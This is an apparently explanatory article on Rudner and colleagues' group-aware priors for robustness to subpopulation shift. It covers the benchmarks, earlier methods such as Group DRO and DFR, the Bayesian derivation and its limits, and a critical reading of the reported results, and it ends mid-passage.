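# Tim G. J. Rudner's group-aware priors for robustness to subpopulation shift

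## Subpopulation shift and the methods that came before

Group-aware priors (GAP) are probability distributions over a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. They favour values with which the network predicts well on every group in the data, including groups with very few examples. A classifier trained with such a prior should perform better when the mix of groups it encounters in use differs from the mix in its training data. Tim G. J. Rudner, Ya Shi Zhang, Andrew Gordon Wilson and Julia Kempe introduced these priors in *Mind the GAP* (2024). All four worked at New York University, and Kempe also worked at Meta's research laboratory FAIR. They presented the paper orally at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS) in Valencia in May 2024.

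### Groups and shifts

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a few classes. The usual training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the classifier's parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, give the example of photographs of cows and camels in which most cows stand on grass and most camels in desert. A model that sorts these photographs by landscape gets most of them right, so it can reach a low average loss while learning little about the animals, but it fails on a cow in the desert.

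The landscape is here an attribute, and its link to the label is a spurious correlation: it holds in the training data but need not hold in use. A group is the set of examples that share a class label and an attribute, so two animals and two landscapes make four groups. If $p_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, the training data and the data in use are two mixtures of the same ingredients:

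$$p_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g\, p_g, \qquad p_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g\, p_g .$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the groups' shares, and each set sums to one. Subpopulation shift means that $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$ while every $p_g$ stays the same. For example, cows in the desert become more common but look the same as before. Nobody knows $\beta$ at training time, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any group, alongside average accuracy.

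Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted such shifts by cause, and Rudner and colleagues follow them.

- **Spurious correlation.** The attribute tracks the label in training and stops doing so in use. In chest X-rays, the scanning position or the font of the printed text can go with the diagnosis in the training images and have nothing to do with it elsewhere.
- **Attribute shift.** Some value of the attribute is rare within a class in training and more common in use. A model that has to judge whether one sentence follows from another may see very few true cases containing the word "never", and so get little practice on them.
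- **Class shift.** The classes themselves become more or less common. In MIMICNotes, a collection of clinical notes for predicting patient mortality, one outcome is much rarer than the other, and a model trained on the notes leans towards the common one.

Rudner and colleagues illustrate class shift with a different example, the face dataset CelebA. They say blond hair is more common in the test set than in training, but by their own counts it is less common, at 13.3 percent in the test set and 14.9 percent in training.

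Yang and colleagues also show where each shift enters a prediction. They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which bear on the label in any setting, and attributes $a$. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

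The first factor is the same in training and in use. Spurious correlations and attribute shifts distort the second, because they make an attribute look like evidence for or against a label. Class shifts distort the third. Yang and colleagues add a fourth type of shift, in which some attribute never occurs in training, but Rudner and colleagues do not address it.

### The three benchmarks

Rudner and colleagues tested their method on three datasets that were already standard. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95 percent of landbirds appear against a forest.

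CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person's hair is blond, and the attribute is gender. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used these words when they had to write a contradiction, and about three quarters of the training pairs that contain one of them are contradictions.

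| Benchmark | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
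| | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |

These counts come from the appendix of *Mind the GAP*. The main text lists the Waterbirds percentages under the wrong groups, but Sagawa and colleagues confirm that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.

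A classifier can have high average accuracy and still get every example in one group wrong. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95 percent. On the test set, where each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, the same rule is right half the time. Its worst-group accuracy is zero on both sets. In CelebA, the 1,387 blond men are under one percent of the 162,770 training images, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score 99 percent. When papers in this field report average test accuracy, they usually weight the groups by their training shares, as Sagawa and colleagues did, so the average describes accuracy on data with the training set's mix of groups.

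Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, the portion set aside for tuning, and it holds more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set does. A practitioner who split off part of the available data at random would not get this balance. The difference matters for any method that trains on the validation set, as several of the later ones do.

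### Minimizing the worst group's loss

The most direct response to the problem is to change what training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $f_\theta$ for the network, $\ell$ for the loss and $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group $g$. A weighted average of group losses is largest when all the weight sits on the worst group, so this amounts to training for the least favourable $\beta$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the network by a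 step proportional to the group's weight.

With ordinary settings, Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. Large networks can fit every training example, so all the group losses go to nearly zero and minimizing the largest one has little effect. The errors on rare groups show up only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used much stronger regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either stopped training early or raised the penalty on large parameters from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds. Regularized Group DRO beat ERM by 10 to 40 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. They also tried adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and test than large ones.

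A simpler option is to fix the weights in advance, for example by sampling every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting gives the Group DRO solution when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters. They also gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, which neural networks have.

The main practical drawback of Group DRO is that it requires a group label for every training example. For a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

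### Working with few group labels

Some researchers tried to guess the missing group labels. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) first trained a model by ERM for a limited number of steps and collected the training examples it still got wrong. A model at that stage tends to fit the groups where the spurious correlation holds and misclassify the others, so its mistakes roughly identify the minority groups. They then trained a second model on the same data, with the misclassified examples repeated many times. The method needs no group labels for training, but its results depend on when the first model stops and how often the mistakes are repeated, and Liu and colleagues chose both using a group-labelled validation set.

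If such a set already exists, it can also be used for training. Nam and colleagues used it to fit a model that predicts the attribute, then used that model to label the rest of the training data. Such a model soon becomes confident about the majority and would assign mostly majority labels, so they set a separate confidence threshold for each group to keep the number of labelled examples even across groups. They then ran Group DRO on the predicted labels. On CelebA, 993 labelled images out of 182,637 were enough to come close to the performance of Group DRO with every label.

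Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did without a second network. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), relies on the fact that a typical classifier consists of a long feature extractor, which turns an image or text into a list of numbers, and one final linear layer, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. It goes as follows:

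1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary training data, without group labels.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and throw away the final layer.
3. Take group-labelled data from the validation set, keep all of the smallest group, and cut the other groups down at random to the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves at most 532 images, 133 from each group.
4. Fit a new final layer to these examples from scratch by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute values of the weights) that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
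5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the resulting weights.

Rudner and colleagues describe the penalty as applying to the distance between the new layer and the old one. This differs from Kirichenko and colleagues' account, in which the old layer is not used again.

Kirichenko and colleagues argued that refitting one layer can be enough, even when a network relies on the background, because ERM often learns the useful features but weights them badly. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent on the same birds against plain grey. The network could recognize the birds but relied too heavily on the background. In a second experiment, each image had a digit in its top half and a harder-to-classify object below, and a new linear layer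 could usually recover the object from the frozen features. It failed in the most extreme case, where the digit predicted the label perfectly and the objects were cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than digits.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that features from plain ERM were highly competitive with those from specialized methods on several image and language tasks. However, in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, rebalancing only the final layer helped a good deal under spurious correlations and class shifts, but not under attribute shifts, the type they assign to MultiNLI. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, have since traced the gains from refitting the last layer mainly to better group balance in the held-out data.

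### Priors, posteriors and penalties

Group DRO needed a strong penalty on the parameters, and DFR uses one too. Group-aware priors build on the Bayesian interpretation of such penalties.

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, here the parameters $\theta$, before any data come in. The likelihood is the probability that a given $\theta$ assigns to the data that did come in. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two to get the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ in light of the data $D$:

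$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, and $\theta$ is its chance of heads. The likelihood is $\theta^3$, which is largest at $\theta = 1$, a coin that never lands tails. With a prior proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$, which favours fairer coins, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^4(1-\theta)$ and peaks at 0.8. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation takes the peak of the posterior as the answer and discards the rest of the distribution, including how wide it is.

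For a network trained on $N$ independent examples, the likelihood is a product over the examples, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. MAP estimation then maximizes

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta) + \log p(\theta).$$

In classification, the first term is the usual training loss (the cross-entropy) with its sign reversed, so maximizing it alone is just ERM. The prior contributes the second term. Suppose it is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2$ for each parameter. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert\theta\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters, and its logarithm is $-\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Flipping the signs gives a quantity to minimize:

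$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is the L2 penalty, also known as weight decay. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the prior narrower and the penalty heavier. Similarly, a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak at zero, gives the L1 penalty used in DFR.

Both priors concern only the size of the parameters. In *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this makes it hard to express a preference about the function a network computes, which is usually what people care about. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives the same density to any two networks whose squared parameters have the same sum, even if one misclassifies every blond man.

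## How a group-aware prior is built and used in training

Rudner and colleagues got around this limit in the same 2023 paper with a method they called function-space empirical Bayes (FS-EB). It builds the prior by solving a small inference problem before the real one. The modeller picks a set of inputs, called context points, and starts from a base prior $p(\theta)$, such as a Gaussian. The modeller then supposes that the network's outputs at the context points were observed with Gaussian noise, and that every observed value was zero. Bayes' theorem turns this into a posterior over the parameters, which serves as the prior for training on the real data.

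For a network with one output, let $f_\theta(\hat x)$ be the list of its outputs at the context points and $K$ the covariance matrix of the noise, which stays fixed. The logarithm of the new prior is then

$$\log p_{\text{FS-EB}}(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, f_\theta(\hat x)^\top K^{-1} f_\theta(\hat x) + \log p(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term penalizes outputs far from zero. In a classifier, outputs of zero for every class give equal probabilities, so this prior favours networks whose predictions are uncertain at the context points. The prior is still a distribution over parameters, but it assigns density to each parameter setting based on the network's predictions with that setting.

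### An imagined yes-or-no observation

In *Mind the GAP*, Rudner and colleagues kept this two-stage construction but replaced the imagined outputs with a single imagined answer to the question of whether the model is group-robust. Let $z = 1$ stand for "yes". They set the probability of a yes, for a network with parameters $\theta$, to

$$p(z = 1 \mid \theta) = \exp\!\big(-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_c}[\,c(x, y, \theta)\,]\big).$$

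Here $c$ is a nonnegative cost that grows as the network does worse on an example. The context distribution $p_c$ determines which examples count and how much, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The exponent is never positive, so the probability of a yes lies between 0 and 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly that probability depends on the expected cost. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability is 0.82 for a network with an expected cost of 0.2 and 0.14 for one with an expected cost of 2, a ratio of about six. With $\lambda = 10$, the ratio is about 66 million.

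Nobody observes $z$. The modeller proceeds as if the answer had been yes and applies Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\theta \mid z = 1) = \frac{p(z = 1 \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(z = 1 \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'} .$$

This posterior is the group-aware prior. The integral in the denominator runs over all possible settings of what may be millions of parameters, and no one can compute it. But it is the same number for every $\theta$, so it has no effect on where the peak lies, and MAP estimation needs only the peak. Taking logarithms leaves

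$$\log p(\theta \mid z = 1) = -\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{p_c}[\,c(x, y, \theta)\,] + \log p(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

The FS-EB prior is the special case of the yes-or-no version in which the cost function is $\tfrac{1}{2} f_\theta(\hat x)^\top K^{-1} f_\theta(\hat x)$ and $\lambda$ is 1. That version also allows other cost functions, including ones that use true labels and group membership.

The same freedom lets researchers use the construction for other purposes. In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a related prior that favours uncertainty on inputs meaningfully different from the data. In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) reused the yes-or-no variable in a model that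 predicts deaths in hospital. Their context points are corrupted patient records and X-rays, and pairs in which the record and the X-ray seem to disagree. The target output is again zero. Both papers approximate the whole posterior by variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it. When Rudner and colleagues trained with group-aware priors in 2024, they obtained a single network instead.

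### Which examples count, and how much

The context distribution consists of group-labelled examples, reweighted using an exponent $\gamma$ so that rare groups count for more. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples, each with weight proportional to $n_g^{-\gamma}$, the group's total share is proportional to $n_g \cdot n_g^{-\gamma} = n_g^{1-\gamma}$. On the CelebA validation set, this gives the following shares.

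| Group | Images | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond woman | 8,535 | 43.0% | 25% | 9.4% |
| Non-blond man | 8,276 | 41.7% | 25% | 9.6% |
| Blond woman | 2,874 | 14.5% | 25% | 16.3% |
| Blond man | 182 | 0.9% | 25% | 64.7% |

At $\gamma = 1.5$, one photograph of a blond man weighs as much as about 321 photographs of non-blond women. DFR gives every group the same total weight, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. The drawback of raising $\gamma$ to 1.5 is that the expected cost then depends mostly on the 182 photographs of blond men. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted average over all 19,867 images is about as noisy as a plain average over 433.

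Rudner and colleagues call $\gamma = 1$ "balanced", which is correct if $n_g^{-\gamma}$ is the weight on each image. But their formula for the context distribution, read literally, uses $n_g^{-\gamma}$ to set the probability of drawing each group as a whole. Blond men would then make up 90 percent of the draws at $\gamma = 1$ and 98 percent at $\gamma = 1.5$, and the balanced setting would be $\gamma = 0$. The label "balanced" favours the per-image reading, but anyone who reimplements the method from the formula alone could end up with a much more lopsided prior.

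### Loss under a worst-case perturbation

The obvious cost is the ordinary loss on the context examples. As with Group DRO, that loss has little effect once the network fits every example. Rudner and colleagues use the loss after a worst-case perturbation of the parameters instead:

$$c(x, y, \theta) = \ell\big(f_{\theta + \epsilon}(x), y\big), \qquad \epsilon = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \ell}{\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell \rVert} .$$

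The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Dividing it by its length and multiplying by $\rho$ gives a step of length $\rho$ in that direction. For small $\rho$, the cost function is approximately $\ell + \rho \lVert \nabla_\theta \ell \rVert$, so it penalizes both a high loss and a loss that would grow quickly if the parameters moved a little.

The step comes from an existing training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Si and Yun (2023) describe the two approximations behind it in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*. The step is meant to reach the point of highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\theta$. Finding that point exactly is hard, so SAM approximates the loss as linear, which puts the highest point in the direction of the gradient. The resulting step $\epsilon$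 depends on $\theta$, so an exact derivative would involve the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. SAM drops that term by treating $\epsilon$ as a constant once it is computed, which is called a stop-gradient.

Si and Yun illustrate the effect with the function $(xy - 1)^2$, which is zero wherever $xy = 1$. Ordinary gradient descent stops at whichever of these minima it reaches first. SAM with a fixed $\rho$ keeps moving along the curve towards $(1, 1)$, the flattest minimum. At $(1, 1)$ a step of length 0.01 can raise the function to about 0.0002, while at $(10, 0.1)$ a step of that length can raise it to about 0.01.

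For a final linear layer on frozen features, the perturbation has a simple form. Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature vector $h$ and a weight vector $w$. The margin $m = y\, w^\top h$ is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\nabla_w\, \ell = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}\; y\, h .$$

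The fraction is a positive number, so it cancels when one divides by the length, and the worst-case step is $\epsilon = -\rho\, y\, h / \lVert h \rVert$. The margin after the step is

$$y\,(w + \epsilon)^\top h = m - \rho\, \frac{h^\top h}{\lVert h \rVert} = m - \rho\, \lVert h \rVert .$$

The cost is therefore $\log(1 + e^{-(m - \rho \lVert h \rVert)})$, the ordinary loss with a larger margin requirement. Suppose $m = 2$, $\lVert h \rVert = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The perturbed margin is 1, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. An example that the layer classifies correctly by a modest distance continues to affect training. If the perturbed margin is positive, every weight vector within distance $\rho$ of $w$ also classifies the example correctly. (A layer with a separate weight vector for each of the two classes gives $\sqrt{2}\,\rho \lVert h \rVert$ in place of $\rho \lVert h \rVert$.)

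All this assumes a separate step for each example. A single step computed from a batch's average loss cannot be the worst one for every example. It lowers each margin by at most $\rho \lVert h \rVert$, and it can raise the margins of examples whose gradients oppose the batch's average gradient.

The extra margin depends on the length of the feature vector, not on the group. Rare groups benefit because the context distribution gives their margins more weight in the average.

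### The training objective

With a Gaussian base prior centred on zero, MAP estimation under the group-aware prior amounts to minimizing

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{p_c}\big[\,\ell\big(f_{\theta + \epsilon}(x), y\big)\big] .$$

The terms are the data loss, the L2 penalty and a new robustness term. Training starts from a network that has already gone through ERM, and it can update all the parameters or only those of the final layer. One step goes as follows:

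1. Draw a batch of ordinary examples and compute the gradient of their loss and of the L2 penalty.
2. Draw a second batch from the context distribution, compute the gradient of its loss, and rescale it to length $\rho$ to get $\epsilon$.
3. Compute the gradient of the context loss again at $\theta + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ held constant.
4. Multiply this second gradient by $\lambda$, add it to the first, and update $\theta$ itself, without the perturbation.

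The robustness term requires two gradient computations per step, compared with one for an ordinary loss. The extra computation is small when training updates only the final layer, because the frozen part of the network has to process each example only once.

### How far the Bayesian reading holds

The derivation describes training as inferring the most probable network, given the data and a prior that favors robustness. Several details of the method fit this description loosely.

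In the appendix, Rudner and colleagues explain that they used validation data for both the data loss and the robustness term for simplicity, and that the data loss could use the training data instead. A prior is supposed to express what one knew before seeing the data in the likelihood, but here the same labelled examples enter both. In the coin example, the prior $\theta(1-\theta)$ and three heads gave a peak at 0.8. Someone who used the three tosses to sharpen the prior and then counted them again in the likelihood would get $\theta^7(1-\theta)$, which peaks at 0.875, without any new evidence.

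For a method that reports only the peak, double counting amounts to a change of weights. Set $\rho$ to zero, let $q_n$ be the share of example $n$ in the context distribution, and the data loss and the robustness term merge into

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (1 + \lambda\, q_n)\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) .$$

When both terms share their data, the perturbation is the only part of the objective that goes beyond ordinary training on reweighted examples, which needs no prior to justify it. Using the training data in the first term would separate the two sources, but it would also change the mix of groups. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land are 11 percent of the validation images and 1.2 percent of the training images, so the data loss would push the model harder towards the spurious correlation. Lechuga López and colleagues also draw their context points from the data they train on, but their overlap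 is milder because they corrupt many of the inputs and replace all the labels with zeros, so they do not count the same labels twice.

The meaning of a reported $\lambda$ also depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss over the data. The final objective in *Mind the GAP*, like the version above, sums the loss but averages the cost over the context distribution. Taken literally on the 19,867 validation images of CelebA, $\lambda = 1$ would give the whole robustness term about the weight of one example. Training code usually averages the loss over a batch, so $\lambda = 1$ gives the two terms equal weight, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 19,867 in the Bayesian formula. With that value and an expected cost of 0.3, the probability of a yes is $e^{-5960}$. This is not a credible belief about whether a network is robust, but MAP estimation still works because it only compares one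 network with another.

When Rudner and colleagues refitted only the final layer, they set weight decay to zero. This removes the L2 term and leaves a flat base prior, with the same density everywhere. Over an unbounded space, that density has an infinite total, so it is not a probability distribution. Statisticians often accept such priors if the posterior has a finite total, which here depends on the data. If no weight vector classifies all the examples correctly, the loss grows in every direction that changes the predictions, and the posterior has a peak. If some weight vector does classify them all correctly, scaling it up keeps lowering the loss, so there is no most probable setting and the result depends on when training stops. The 1,199 validation images of Waterbirds probably fall into this second case for any network with more than 1,199 features in its last layer, because a linear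 layer with that many features can usually fit any labelling.

Whether a prior is flat also depends on which parameters describe the model. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, showed that the most probable parameters do not in general give the most probable function, and that one can reparameterize any model so that an arbitrary parameter setting becomes the MAP estimate. For example, if we describe the coin by its log-odds, $\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, instead of its chance of heads, probability densities pick up a factor of $\theta(1-\theta)$. The posterior becomes proportional to $\theta^5(1-\theta)^2$, and its peak moves from $\theta = 0.8$ to about 0.71, even though the coin, the prior belief and the tosses are the same.

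Although the prior is stated through predictions, its cost can differ between two parameter settings that compute the same function, because the perturbation is a step in the parameters. Without the perturbation, the cost would be the same for both. Consider a model that predicts the product $xy$ of its two parameters. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ make identical predictions, yet in Si and Yun's example the perturbation favours the first. In many large networks, different parameters can also give the same predictions, since one can scale up one layer and scale down the next without changing any output.

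Directly estimating the most probable function adds a correction term to the objective and can take orders of magnitude more computation. Qiu and colleagues found that with neural networks the correction term admits trivial solutions of infinite density. When they tested an approximation that needs less computation, ordinary MAP estimation over parameters was often as accurate. The dependence on parametrization is thus a gap in the theory, but it is weak evidence against the method's practical value.

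The last difficulty is that the stop-gradient makes training ignore how $\epsilon$ changes with $\theta$, so the updates do not follow the gradient of the cost as defined. Rudner and colleagues answer in their appendix that, given differentiability, some other density exists whose gradient matches the updates. This is right with one parameter, since integrating the updates gives a function whose gradient matches them. With several parameters, a smooth field of updates is the gradient of some function only if its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, is symmetric. Si and Yun make the same point about SAM, writing that such a function, which they call a virtual loss, always exists in one dimension but that in several "there is no such guarantee".

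A small example shows that differentiability is not enough. Take the smooth loss $L(a, b) = a + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 b$ with two parameters. At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the perturbation is a step of length $\rho$ along $a$. Let $G_a$ and $G_b$ be the two components of the gradient at the perturbed point. Working out how they change near the origin gives

$$\frac{\partial G_a}{\partial b} = \rho + \rho^2, \qquad \frac{\partial G_b}{\partial a} = \rho .$$

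A matching density can exist only if these are equal, but they differ by $\rho^2$. This difference is small when $\rho$ is small, so the updates may still approximately follow some density. For a deep network trained in full, though, the claim that training finds the peak of a posterior is an unproven approximation.

The objection to ignoring the step's derivative does not apply when only a linear final layer changes and each example gets its own perturbation. The step $-\rho\, y\, h / \lVert h \rVert$ does not depend on $w$, so its derivative with respect to $w$ is zero. In the two-class case, the updates follow the exact gradient of $\log(1 + e^{-(m - \rho \lVert h \rVert)})$, and the corresponding prior density is easy to write down. If one step is computed for a whole batch, its direction depends on $w$, so the objection applies again.

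## The experiments, and what explains the gains

Rudner and colleagues tested group-aware priors on two standard networks: ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. They first trained each network by ERM on the benchmark's training set, without group labels. They then refitted it with the prior on 85 percent of the group-labelled validation set and used the other 15 percent to choose settings such as $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$. One version updates only the final layer and the other updates the whole network. The accuracies below are in percent. Those for GAP are means over ten trials, and the ± figures are standard errors.

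| Method | Waterbirds worst | Waterbirds average | CelebA worst | CelebA average | MultiNLI worst | MultiNLI average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 ± 1.0 | 98.1 | 46.9 ± 1.3 | 95.3 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 82.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 77.7 | 81.4 |
| DFR | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 94.2 | 88.3 ± 0.5 | 91.3 | 74.7 ± 0.3 | 82.1 |
| GAP last layer | 93.2 ± 0.2 | 94.6 | 90.2 ± 0.3 | 91.7 | 74.3 ± 0.2 | 81.9 |
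| GAP all layers | 93.8 ± 0.1 | 95.6 | 90.2 ± 0.3 | 91.5 | 77.8 ± 0.6 | 82.5 |

Compared with ERM, full-network GAP raises worst-group accuracy by 19 points on Waterbirds, 43 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, but lowers average accuracy by 0.3 to 3.8 points.

The two GAP rows differ in their settings as well as in the number of layers trained. According to the main text, both versions use the same settings, but the appendix lists different ones. On CelebA, the last-layer version uses $\lambda = 30$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, and the full-network version uses $\lambda = 200$ and $\gamma = 4$. If $\gamma$ sets the weight of each image, $\gamma = 4$ puts more than 99.9 percent of the context weight on blond men.

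### How strong the 2024 claim was

Rudner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on all three benchmarks for the full-network version of GAP and on two for the last-layer version. The full-network version's lead is clearest on Waterbirds, where it beats DFR by 0.9 points, about six times the standard error of the difference. On MultiNLI it leads Group DRO by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.6, which is a tie. On CelebA the closest competitor in their comparison is the pseudo-labelling method of Nam and colleagues, at 89.8 ± 0.8, so GAP's lead there is also within the error. The last-layer version is 0.4 points behind DFR on MultiNLI.

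The CelebA claim also does not account for progressive data expansion, a 2023 method that trains on a small balanced set first and then adds more data. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) list its worst-group accuracy as 91.0 ± 0.4 in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, but the 2024 comparison does not include the method.

The standard errors measure how much the result varies when training is repeated, but leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of test images. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so one photograph moves that group's accuracy by 0.56 points. If blond men are the worst group, GAP's lead over DFR amounts to three or four photographs. If we treat the 180 as a random sample, an accuracy of 90.2 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, seven times the reported one. Both methods are tested on the same photographs,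 so some of this error cancels in the comparison, but calculating how much would require their predictions on each image.

Tuning adds more noise. Fifteen percent of the validation set contains about 20 waterbirds on land, or 27 blond men, so a single image changes that group's tuning accuracy by 5 or 3.7 points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared DFR, Group DRO and three other methods on small datasets whose validation data had the same strong spurious correlation as the training data. They concluded that the shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable. GAP had an easier task on Waterbirds because the validation set's backgrounds are balanced. With the training set's mix, the 1,199 validation images would include about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and only two of them would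 be used for tuning.

Group DRO needs four times as many group labels as GAP on Waterbirds and eight times as many on CelebA, so GAP has a practical advantage even where their accuracies tie. But GAP also has the advantage of training on validation images that Group DRO uses only for tuning, and these are especially valuable on Waterbirds. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a network's features fixed and refitted its last layer on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent with training data and 92.5 percent with validation data. On CelebA, the figures were 87.6 and 89.4 percent.

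### Group balance in the held-out data

DFR achieves most of the last-layer version's gain over ERM. Refitting the last layer with GAP beats ERM by 18.3 points on Waterbirds, 43.3 on CelebA and 8.4 on MultiNLI, while its differences from DFR are +0.3, +1.9 and −0.4. Any explanation of the large gains therefore has to apply to last-layer retraining in general.

Hill and colleagues looked for an explanation of the gains in a controlled experiment. They defined the group ratio as the number of minority examples in a class divided by the number of majority examples. They removed data to set this ratio to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately in the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data fixed and the classes equal in size. For each combination, they trained a network by ERM on the training set, refitted its last layer on the held-out set, and compared the result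 with a network trained by ERM on both sets together.

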